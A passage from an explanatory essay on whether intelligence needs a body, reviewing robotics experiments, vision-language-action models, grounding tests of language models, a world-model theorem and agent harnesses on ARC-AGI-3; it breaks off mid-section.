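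Collins and colleagues attribute this speed to the body because earlier attempts to teach two-legged robots had needed far more trials or ready-made movements. They did not run the same algorithm on a conventional body, so the comparison is only suggestive. The software clearly mattered too. The learning system updates an estimate of how well things are likely to go from each state. When Collins and colleagues kept this estimate from an earlier session and erased everything else, the robot learned to walk in about two minutes. Improving this one component made learning roughly five times as fast, with no change to the body.

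### Robots built in layers

In the 1980s, Brooks was trying to get intelligent behaviour out of simple controllers. His robot Allen had three layers. The lowest used sonar to keep away from obstacles, the second sent the robot off in a random direction every ten seconds or so, and the third looked for distant places and steered towards them. Because the lowest layer kept running, the third did not have to plan a route around chairs and people.

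Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its wheels brought the arm in front of a can. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and began reaching when they stopped, so the state of the robot's body replaced a message between two parts of the software.

In 1991 the philosopher David Kirsh replied to Brooks in the article *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* He argued that much human behaviour depends on things people can't sense at the time, such as next week's appointment, and that handling them takes concepts and internal representations. Brooks's layered approach worked well for machines with narrow jobs, and iRobot, a company he co-founded, went on to sell millions of robot vacuum cleaners. But developers who want robots to do many different jobs have mostly moved to large learned networks.

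### Bodies that evolve

Passive walkers and Herbert both depended on clever designers. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, replaced the designer with simulated evolution. Their creatures have a sphere for a head and up to ten cylindrical limbs with motorised joints. Each run began with 576 random bodies and went as follows:

1. A neural network learns to control each body by trial and error, over 5 million interactions with its surroundings.
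2. The program draws four bodies at random and picks the one that performs best after learning.
3. It copies that body with a mutation, such as an extra limb or a joint that bends further.
4. A new network learns to control the copy from scratch. The copy joins the population and the oldest member drops out.

Parents pass on their bodies but not what they have learned. A run tested about 4,000 bodies over about ten generations in less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

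Gupta and colleagues evolved bodies in three settings: flat ground, ground with hills, steps and rubble, and the same rough ground with a box to push to a target. They then had untrained networks learn eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope or patrolling between two points, with the ten best bodies from each setting. Bodies from the box-pushing setting beat those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from both rough settings had a larger advantage over those from flat ground when the networks had a fifth of the training.

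Later generations also learned faster. The time needed to reach a fixed standard halved within ten generations, although the program selected bodies only for their performance at the end of learning. In one line of descent on flat ground, the eighth-generation body reached the first generation's final score in a fifth of the time. Gupta and colleagues found that bodies that wasted less energy learned faster, and that evolution produced more and more bodies that were stable without control. They suggest that such bodies are easier to control, much as a passive walker is. Their evidence for this is a correlation, so some other feature of the bodies could be responsible.

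In a related result, *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021) measured the speed of evolved robots before and after each learned to walk, and found that the average gain from learning grew steadily over 30 generations. *What if eye...?* extends this kind of experiment to the senses by evolving the eyes and neural circuits of simulated agents to find out which environmental pressures produce which kinds of vision.

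Gupta and colleagues call a body "intelligent" if it helps a learner master new tasks, so the claim that complex environments produce intelligent bodies is less surprising than it sounds. All eight tests involved moving around or pushing things, and a body that is good for those tasks might not help at all with arithmetic.

The result is evidence that bodies matter, but it also shows large gains from improving a single component, since the learning algorithm stayed the same and only the bodies changed. There was no recursive self-improvement, because the creatures had no influence on the program that mutated and selected them. Bodies that were easier to control made learning faster, but faster learning did not make the evolutionary program better at finding bodies.

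### Whether a body computes

Some roboticists call cases like these "morphological computation" because, in their view, the body does part of the controller's calculation. Vincent Müller and Matej Hoffmann (2017) object in *What Is Morphological Computation?* that a body which makes control easier usually isn't computing anything. A passive walker's leg swings forward in time to catch the machine, but it only follows the laws of motion, as a falling stone does, and nobody encodes a problem in it or reads an answer from it.

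Müller and Hoffmann distinguish bodies that help control, bodies that help perception, and the rare bodies that actually compute. Reservoir computing provides examples of the last kind. Engineers feed a signal into a complicated physical system, such as a soft silicone arm, and train a simple program to extract the answer to a calculation from the arm's wobbling.

The objection to the word "computation" is correct. If every physical process that saves a controller some work counted as computation, a flat floor would be computing too. The engineering result still stands, since the Cornell robot needs far less control than ASIMO. But the objection does remove one argument for thinking that minds extend into bodies. If the leg isn't computing, removing it takes away something useful to the controller but no part of a calculation. A designer can then ask how much extra computing would make up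 for a worse body. For walking, the amount has turned out to be manageable, since ASIMO walked, though it used a lot of electricity.

### Vision-language-action models

The most ambitious attempt to make up for bodies with learning starts from models trained on text and images. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a vision-language-action model as a general controller built on a model that already processes images and text. The controller receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs a movement command or a short sequence of them.

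Most of these models first learn by imitation. People operate a robot by remote control, and the model learns to reproduce what they did in each recorded situation. Small errors build up with this method. If the gripper drifts slightly to one side, the robot may end up in a position that no recording covers and from which it hasn't learned to recover. Developers reduce the problem by having a person take over when the robot goes wrong and adding the correction to the training data.

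If scaling one learner works for bodies as it has for text, these models should get better at handling new homes, objects and robots as their data grow. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported in *π0.5* (2025) that its model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Performance improved as the data covered more places, and with about 100 places the model did roughly as well as one trained on data from the test rooms. Only about 400 hours of the data came from mobile robots doing household jobs. Much of the rest came from other kinds of robots and from the web, so knowledge evidently transfers between sources.

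Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, when they varied how many environments and objects a robot saw while learning tasks such as pouring water. Performance in new places with new objects improved roughly as a power law, and variety mattered much more than extra demonstrations in the same place. Under a power law, performance keeps improving as environments are added, but each further gain requires more of them than the last. If errors fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of environments, for example, cutting the failure rate from 20 to 10 per cent would take four times as many environments, and cutting it to 5 per cent would take sixteen times the original number. Someone has to take a robot or a recording device to each environment to collect the data.

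The robotics company Generalist announced in November 2025 that it had trained a model called GEN-0 on 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of real manipulation. It says that larger models keep improving predictably as data grow, while small ones stop learning from new data. Google DeepMind claims some transfer between bodies. According to its 2025 report on Gemini Robotics 1.5, skills that the model had practised only on one two-armed robot also worked on a different pair of arms and on a humanoid.

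All of these companies tested their own products on tasks they had chosen. University of Pennsylvania researchers got less impressive results when they tested π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, in their own laboratory. *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (Wang, Leonard and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 300 trials, in which the robot got about 42 per cent of the way through a task on average. It sometimes froze halfway, and rewording an instruction could change the result. But the model had not been trained in that laboratory, and a few years earlier a robot in a new room with new objects would usually have achieved nothing.

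So a single learner can work in new homes and with new objects, and to some extent in new bodies. But scaling it up depends on physical experience, which is much harder to collect than text. Robots also don't yet seem able to collect it easily on their own. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mirchandani and others in which data that robots collected on their own often brought only modest gains, which levelled off and sometimes reversed.

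### Brooks on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that companies are using the wrong data when they try to teach humanoid robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 in each fingertip, and a video records nothing from any of them. He cites an experiment in which a woman lit a match easily, then struggled to do it again after her fingertips were numbed, although she could still see and move her hand.

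He also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and compress sound and pictures. Touch has no comparable tradition, so he thinks nobody yet knows what to record, let alone how to record enough of it.

The newest results suggest that robot hands learn more from video than Brooks expects. Kareer and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, added videos of people to a robot's training and roughly doubled its performance on tasks that only the people had demonstrated. Only models already trained on a wide variety of robot data benefited. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained a model on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video of people. Each doubling of the video reduced prediction errors by about the same amount, and the training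 raised average success with a many-jointed robot hand by 54 per cent over a model without it.

These results don't refute the claim about touch. A robot can learn a good deal from video and still be unable to find a key at the bottom of a bag. The case of Ian Waterman, who lost all sense of touch and limb position below the neck at the age of 19, suggests how far sight can go. He taught himself to walk, dress and write again by watching his limbs, but it took him years, and he collapsed if the lights went out. Sight partly replaced touch for him, but it was much slower and required constant concentration. If robots are similar, a lack of touch data would make them slow and clumsy at some jobs but still capable of most. And the data are missing only because few people have collected them. The lack of touch data that Brooks identifies is a serious practical bottleneck for dexterity, but it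 isn't a reason to think that a learner couldn't use such data if it had them.

### Language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner

A household robot must decide where to go and what to do next, as well as handle objects skillfully. Andon Labs (2025), a company that tests AI systems on practical jobs, isolated this decision-making in *Butter-Bench*. It put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner that had a camera but no arm, so dexterity hardly mattered. The models were asked to help deliver butter in an office. They had to find a package, work out which bag was likely to contain the butter, notice if the person who wanted it had moved, and wait for that person to take it.

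The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95 per cent. The models did worst at planning multi-stage routes and at social understanding. A Google model trained specifically to reason about the physical world did no better than Google's general model.

The people and the models used the same robot, so its body can't explain the gap. The gap may have arisen because the people had spent their lives moving around buildings and waiting for one another, or because the models were poor at interpreting images from a camera near the floor, which better training on images might fix. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also covered only one robot and a handful of tasks, and the models date from 2025, so the score is no longer a good guide to what the best systems can do.

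### Self-improvement with real robots

Even if robots can learn general skills, they may not be able to improve themselves quickly. Luo and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence in October 2026, define recursive self-improvement strictly. The part of the system that revises the learning procedure, which they call the improver, must learn something from one revision that makes its next revision better, and must then help to improve itself. A robot that gets better at grasping doesn't qualify, and neither does a fixed training procedure that keeps producing better robots.

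They use the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. There are several ways to fix it:

1. A person can demonstrate the missing movement, which improves the controller.
2. New contact data can correct the robot's world model if it mistakes a light touch for a firm hold.
3. The robot can store a recovery that worked and use it again.
4. The improver can change how the robot learns, for example by collecting different attempts or judging them differently.

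Only the fourth changes how the robot learns, and it becomes recursive only if the improver gets better at making such changes. Some systems already do part of this. ENPIRE lets AI coding agents modify a robot's training software based on real experiments, and Eureka rewrites the code that scores a simulated robot's behaviour.

A program that rewrites its own code can test thousands of versions in parallel and can usually restore the previous version if one fails. Each attempt with a real robot takes time, causes wear and often requires a person to put the objects back, and restoring the old software does not repair anything the robot broke. Sensors can also misjudge whether a grasp succeeded, and the robot then practises the mistake. A correction that works for one gripper may not work for its replacement.

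Gupta and colleagues simulated about 4,000 bodies with 5 million interactions each, a total of 20 billion, in less than 16 hours. A single real robot that managed 20 interactions per second would need more than 30 years, not counting repairs or the time to build 4,000 bodies. Simulation is therefore the obvious way around the bottleneck, as far as the simulator is accurate. A fleet of robots is another way, but it requires money and factory capacity, which better software alone does not supply.

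Luo and colleagues found good evidence that physical experience can improve a robot's behaviour, its later learning and even its learning procedure, but none of the physical studies they reviewed isolated a gain due to recursion. Hardly anyone has run the necessary comparison, so this doesn't show that recursion fails. They propose an experiment with two rounds of revision to test whether what an improver learns in the first round makes its second revision better than it would otherwise be.

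The outcome would affect how quickly improvement could proceed. Suppose the first round takes 100 hours of robot time. If experience lets the improver complete each later round in half the time of the one before, any number of rounds would fit into 200 hours. If every round still takes 100 hours, ten rounds take 1,000 hours, however fast the improver thinks between them. Resets and wear set a minimum time per round, so the halving would eventually stop, but nobody has yet measured how close to that minimum a good improver could get.

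## Tests of AI models trained mainly on text

Researchers can use a language model without a body to test whether a learner needs one to become generally intelligent, an experiment nobody could run on a child. If the model becomes generally intelligent, a learner does not need a body of its own. If it fails in some particular way, the failure may be a clue to what bodies contribute.

Tests of text-trained models have a serious confound, because people with bodies wrote the text. Someone who writes that a kettle was too hot to hold passes on a little of what they learned by touching it, and a model trains on an enormous number of such sentences. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) points out that if language already encodes rich sensory information, the boundary between linguistic and bodily knowledge blurs. The success of a text-trained model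 therefore can't show that intelligence could exist in a world without bodies.

Most current models learn from more than text. Developers also train them on images and use reinforcement learning on digital tasks. For example, a model might write a program and earn a reward if the program passes its tests. A model trained this way has acted on an environment and received feedback. Older text-only models are a better test of what language alone can teach, but they are weaker in general, so their failures are harder to attribute to the lack of a body.

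### Word ratings

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how models and people rate about 4,400 English words. They took the human ratings from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a thing through each of six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body. Raters might judge, for example, how exciting a flower is, or how much they experience it by smell or with the torso.

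Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which had learned only from text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images. Each model rated the words four times. The researchers first asked the models how much they experienced what a word refers to by sensing or moving. The models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much people experience it that way. The test therefore measures knowledge of people's experience, and a blind person could in principle do well on the visual part.

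People don't agree perfectly with one another either, so Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people significantly less than two people agreed with each other.

| Kind of feature | Comparisons (four models on each feature) | Comparisons in which the model was not significantly below the human standard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
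| Motor | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 achieved all six successes on sensory and motor features and met the standard on all seven other features. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reports some of the correlations with average human ratings. For how good or bad a thing is, both GPT models had correlations above 0.90. For actions of the foot and leg, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

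Rating words on one feature at a time misses how features combine. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people consider pasta more like noodles because it also looks and tastes like them. Xu and colleagues therefore compared how models and people arrange words by overall similarity, and again found the closest agreement on features that were neither sensory nor motor. The GPT models did almost as well on sensory features but much worse on motor ones. The Google models did much worse on sensory features, and no worse on motor features than on sensory ones.

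Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on movement. People may seldom describe in writing which muscles they use, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. A model could catch up by reading more descriptions of movement if the first explanation is right, but extra text would not help much if the second is. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right.

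### Whether images made the difference

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely related to sight. In the 2023 version of the study, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for the visual rating and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy a word is to picture. Across all 18 features, how strongly a feature was linked to sight explained about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM 2. Xu and colleagues infer that visual training makes models more human-like and that the benefit spreads to related features such as touch.

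The inference is plausible, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, and OpenAI has published few details. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They present this as support for their general pattern, but it means that a model can reach GPT-4's level without images. In another study of sensory ratings, *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4 came closer to human ratings than GPT-4o, a later model that OpenAI trained on text, images and sound together.

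### Judgements of pitch, colour and taste

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues compare learning about human perception from text to trying to work out from a vanished alien species' writing how it perceived the world. They described pairs of sounds, colours and tastes to GPT models in text and asked how similar the two items in each pair were. For example, a model might be given only the frequencies of two notes or the numerical codes for two colours.

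The best model's correlation with human judgements was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.84 for colour. It was lower for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and timbre (0.42), the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute. The consonant result is better than it looks, because the judgements of two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.63. Marjieh and colleagues had no such figure for taste or timbre, where disagreement among people may also explain part of the shortfall.

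The models reproduced some of the structure of human perception. They judged notes an octave apart to be especially similar, as Western listeners do, and GPT-4's judgements of colours formed a colour wheel. The researchers had collected the pitch and consonant data themselves, so the models could not have memorised the answers. GPT-4 could still have looked up standard notes in a memorised table of frequencies, but when the researchers shifted every note slightly off its standard frequency, the correlation with human judgements rose from 0.92 to 0.95.

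Better training on text could explain all of GPT-4's gains over the other models, without any contribution from images. Its advantage was about the same for colour as for pitch and taste, and training on pictures is unlikely to explain better judgements of pitch. When Marjieh and colleagues showed GPT-4 the colours themselves, it did no better (0.77) than when they gave it only the colours' names (0.79).

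The two studies used different tasks, so their findings on what text can teach don't contradict each other. A person can know that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing how much people use their eyes, rather than their hands, to experience "furniture". Writers have described the relations among colours and notes very precisely, partly because painters and musicians needed to, but there is less writing about exactly how the torso moves when someone picks a flower.

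### Knowledge that models do not volunteer

Later work suggests that part of the gap in ratings comes from how models use information they already contain. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on human ratings of about 2,400 English words. On a separate set of words, agreement between the model's overall arrangement of the words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Extra training on Dutch ratings raised agreement in English to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model also improved on movement. Before the extra training, GPT-4o-mini gave the word "shouter" fairly even ratings across categories. Afterwards it gave high ratings for hearing and for the mouth, as people do.

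The model probably already had much of the information about what shouting involves and learned how to express it on the scale, since ratings of 2,400 words could hardly teach it that from scratch. But a model trained on questions and answers about the senses improved very little at giving ratings, so Wu and colleagues may have taught a skill specific to one kind of test. The training data also came from people with bodies, so this is another case of a model getting bodily knowledge secondhand.

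Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a similar contrast in 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They asked each model to list any properties, situations or associations for abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: sensing and movement, emotion and other internal states, social life, and verbal association.

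Models listed far more verbal associations than people did and far fewer feelings. They mentioned sensing and movement about as often as people did, but for different words. The best correlation between a model's pattern and the human one was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked models to rate how closely words relate to colour, movement, emotion and so on, the best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. The researchers also found features inside Google's Gemma models that tracked some of these categories, and strengthening a feature made the model list more properties in that feature's category.

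When asked, a model can report that people connect a word with a feeling, but it may not mention the feeling otherwise. This differs from how people respond, but it isn't clearly a deficit in intelligence. For example, a model that answers "justice" with "law" isn't wrong, even if a person would mention anger.

### Maps inside language models

The ratings test what models write, but researchers have also looked inside models for knowledge of space, which people normally acquire by moving around. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the names of 39,585 places to Llama-2, a family of text-trained models, and recorded their internal activity. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that predicts latitude and longitude from weighted sums of the activity values, and tested it on places not used to fit it.

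The probe's score was R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that its predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average location scores 0. The largest model reached 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for the United States, but only 0.36 for New York City.

A high score doesn't prove that the model contains a map, because the model might only record which country each place is in. The probe could then learn from its training examples where each country lies, and put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by fitting new probes with one country left out. Their error measure, which runs from 0 to about 0.5 for random guessing, rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. For boroughs of New York, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43,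 close to guessing.

Simple word associations can also help predict where places are. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the test with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to appear together. The names of towns in the same region appear near similar words about food, weather and language, so their vectors are similar. These vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 without a language model. Another kind of vector, built for individual Wikipedia articles, did as well as a small language model. Llama-2 still did better, but mostly by putting places in the right country. Within a country, every method ordered places poorly.

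The spelling of a place's name gives clues to its location, since a place ending in "-ville" is more likely to be in France or the United States than in China. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), spelling alone accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw score for world and US places. But the probes also captured 63 to 77 per cent of the variation that spelling left unexplained. For New York, the scores can't show whether the probes detected a map of the city or clues in the names.

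Llama-2 therefore has a lot of geographical information that goes beyond spelling, but much of it could consist of associations between words. To show that a model has something more like a map, researchers need evidence that it uses the information to navigate. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines a network trained on Manhattan's streets. A linear formula recovers the coordinates of intersections from the network with an R² of 0.988. The same formula scores around 0.5 on an untrained network with random weights, so a score that high doesn't require learning. The evidence that the trained network uses spatial information comes from separate experiments on what the paper calls a "goal compass".

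A network's internal map can be useful even if it isn't organized by position. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes one model that developed separate x and y coordinates for locations on a grid. In another case, the network grouped locations by the moves possible from them. This grouping resembles Gibson's view that animals perceive things by what they can do with them, but it developed in a network with no body.

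### Cause and effect in passive data

Geographical knowledge is mostly about how things are arranged. An agent also needs to know what would happen if it changed something, and a record of what usually occurs may not contain the answer. Imagine a machine with a red light and a green light, and a log that records at random moments which are on:

- both lights, 40 per cent of the time
- neither light, 40 per cent of the time
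- only the red light, 10 per cent of the time
- only the green light, 10 per cent of the time

Suppose a log records when a red light and a green light are on, and green is on in 80 per cent of the entries where red is on. The red light might cause the green one to turn on, the green might cause the red to turn on, or a hidden switch might control both. All three arrangements can produce the same log, so more entries would not help tell them apart. Someone could distinguish them by switching each light on by hand and seeing how the other responds.

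| What drives what | Green on, when the log shows red on | Green on, after someone switches red on | Red on, after someone switches green on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red drives green | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Green drives red | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden switch drives both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Passive data can sometimes help identify causes. If the log gave exact times and green always followed red by a second, it would be very unlikely that green drives red. Patterns among three or more variables can also rule out some causal arrangements. A model may also read about an experiment that someone else performed, as with the barometer.

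A new machine that nobody has written about is a harder case, and it is the one that matters for Ma and Narayanan's claim that understanding causes requires interaction. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues had tested something close to this claim in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023).

In the simplest experiment, a simulated world had five variables, some of which affected others. An expert program changed the variables one at a time, watched what happened, and then used what it found to make a chosen variable as large as possible. During training, the learner predicted the expert's actions in recordings from many such worlds, each with different causal links, but never acted itself. The researchers left out every world in which variable D affected variable E.

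They then put the learner in new worlds where D was the best means of raising E, and let it act for the first time. The learner experimented, discovered the link and used it. Its choices matched a strategy of finding causes much more closely than one of following correlations. From the recordings, it had learned how to find such links but no facts about D and E.

In a more complicated simulated world, agents had to find which object was the odd one out and could change objects to test their guesses. Passive learning worked much better in this world when the training data included verbal explanations of why an action had succeeded or what an experiment had shown. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a large language model, trained only to predict text, could apply an experimental strategy to new cases after seeing a few worked examples with explanations.

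Unlike Held and Hein's passive kittens, Lampinen's learner received the expert's actions as well as the expert's observations. The kitten in the gondola saw the results of its partner's movements but had no access to the commands that its partner's brain sent to the muscles. Good records of action can evidently replace some of the practice that a learner would otherwise need.

An expert still had to experiment to create the recordings, and the learner had to experiment at the end because the recordings couldn't show how a new world worked. The result is evidence against the claim that an agent must act while learning how to investigate, but not against the claim that finding out about something truly new may require someone to intervene.

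### A theorem about world models

*General Agents Need World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have a model of the world, in the sense that an observer could work out how the environment behaves from the agent's choices alone. Some embodied accounts instead hold that intelligent agents don't need a world model, generalising from cases such as the robots Brooks built, which managed without a central one.

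The theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in.
2. The rules by which actions change the state stay the same.
3. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
4. For every goal made of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

In the proof, an observer gives the agent goals designed to reveal what it knows about its environment. Suppose pushing a sticky door opens it with probability p, which the observer doesn't know. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals: that the door opens at most k times in n pushes, or that it opens more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so it chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large.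 If n is 50 and the agent changes its choice at about k = 35, then p must be about 35/50, or 0.7. The observer can reconstruct the rules of the whole environment by repeating this for every action in every state.

The error in each estimated probability p̂ has an upper limit:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose an agent always achieves the best possible chance of success (δ = 0), and a door opens half the time. Goals of 51 steps then fix the estimate of the door's chance of opening to within 0.1, and goals of 201 steps fix it to within 0.05. An agent needs more accurate knowledge of its environment to pursue longer goals or to pursue them more reliably. Richens and colleagues also show that agents that pursue goals only one step ahead need no model of the environment, which fits Brooks's success with robots that did narrow jobs.

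The theorem does not assume that the agent has a body. The environment could be a kitchen or a file system, as long as it meets the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also does not specify how the agent learned its model, which could have come from recordings, instructions or its own experiments. It therefore gives more support to the claim that an agent needs knowledge about an environment than to the claim that it needs a lifetime of contact with one.

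The theorem also doesn't prove that today's language models contain accurate models of the world. The real world is only partly visible and keeps changing, and nobody has shown that any language model comes close to the best possible performance on every goal that takes many steps. High scores on some tests are much weaker evidence than the theorem requires.

### From research mathematics to ordinary rooms

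Mathematics is a hard test of abstract thought with little physical content. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of problems whose top level, Tier 4, is research-level mathematics. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

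The two figures are not strictly comparable. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch reports correcting errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would have scored 58 per cent, so most of the rise must come from better models.

Models have done much less well on tests of space and physical events. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested them on distances, sizes and routes in videos filmed while moving through ordinary rooms. People averaged 79 per cent, and the best model scored 33 points lower. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes and colleagues (2025) showed models short videos of possible and impossible events, such as an object vanishing while out of sight. People almost always identified the possible ones, while most models did no better than chance.

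These scores from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026, given how fast the mathematics scores rose. They do show that models became good at university mathematics while they were still poor at judging the layout of a room. That order is odd compared with children, most of whom know that a hidden toy still exists long before they can multiply.

One would expect that order if bodies matter for physical knowledge, but a shortage of the right data would also produce it. Mathematicians write their reasoning down in detail, and a program can often check an answer automatically, but few people write down how far their sofa is from the door. If the shortage of data is the cause, models should catch up when they receive suitable data, even without a body, and there is some evidence for this. *Cambrian-S* (2025) trained a model on about 590,000 examples of spatial questions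 and raised its score on the room videos by 30 points. The model still did poorly on a harder test that required keeping track of very long videos.

Learning from video can also help with simple physics. In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos*, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos. The networks made larger prediction errors on physically impossible events than on possible ones, and these errors could be used to tell the two apart better than chance, even after training on only a week's worth of footage. The networks never touched or moved anything, but their training videos showed objects falling and colliding, in scenes that people had chosen to film.

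### The surviving versions of the claim

Some theorists of embodied cognition hold that abstract concepts develop from bodily experience. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, for example, argue that people understand abstract ideas through metaphors drawn from the body, such as thinking of "more" as "up". If this means that every thinker needs its own bodily experience, the mathematics results refute it as a claim about ability, because a system without such experience can solve problems that most people with mathematics degrees can't. A defender could answer that the system doesn't really understand the mathematics, but the claim would then be about the definition of understanding.

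The results also count against Pothos and Widdows's view that embodiment is essential to achievements such as scientific theories. They don't refute it, because solving an assigned research problem is a lesser achievement than inventing a theory. But anyone who holds this view now needs to say which intellectual tasks a system without a body will continue to fail.

Bakshi argues that no set of test scores shows that a system has met all the requirements of general intelligence. This is a fair warning about mathematics scores, since mathematics is only one field. Bakshi's working definition of general intelligence is the ability to acquire skills in any domain, given enough time and information, and a fixed set of problems does not measure that. A low score on videos of rooms also does not show that a model could never learn to understand them.

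A weaker version of the embodiment claim is easy to defend. Language models may depend on other people's bodies, because their knowledge of kettles, octaves and streets comes from people who had used their hands, ears and legs. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but no comparable system has acquired general knowledge of the world without human data. This dependence still differs from a child's, because each child has to learn from its own body, whereas developers can train any number of models on the same text.

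General intelligence may also depend on an environment. GPT-6 Astra is not a counterexample, because reinforcement learning lets a model learn from the consequences of its actions even when the task is purely digital. A better test would compare models of the same size that had received the same information, some by acting and others from recordings of those actions, and check whether any gap between them persisted in larger models. The gap that Chlapanis and colleagues found in free associations persists in larger models, but nobody has yet shown that letting a model act would close it.

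## Deployed agents: what tools, memory and setting contribute

A language model that rates words or solves a mathematics problem gives one answer and stops. Companies also use models as agents, which take an action, receive the result and act again. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "harness" for everything around the model that makes this possible: the standing instructions, tools, stored memories and rules for when to stop.

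An agent's test score therefore measures the model and harness together. To find out what each contributes, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed, as in the robot experiments.

### One move in an unfamiliar game

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles they have not met before. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small video games without instructions. One of them, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. A move in the middle of such a game goes roughly like this:

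1. **Observation.** The game produces a picture of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The harness passes it to the model as text.
2. **Stored context.** The harness adds the model's notes and whatever it has kept of the earlier moves.
3. **Tool call.** The model asks the harness to run a program that the model wrote earlier, such as a route-finder for the maze. The harness runs it and returns a route.
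4. **Action.** The model replies with one move, such as a key press or a click on a cell, and the harness passes the move to the game.
5. **Result and next step.** The game produces a new picture. Another of Astra's programs compares it with what the model expected. If a patrol is in the wrong place, the model has misunderstood a rule and can correct its notes before moving again.

In Beer's equations, the harness would supply the sensors, the motors and part of the agent's state. The model's weights do not change during a game, so the model retains what it learns about this maze only if the harness stores it.

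### The games and the human baseline

The benchmark has 135 games, of which 25 are public. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts.

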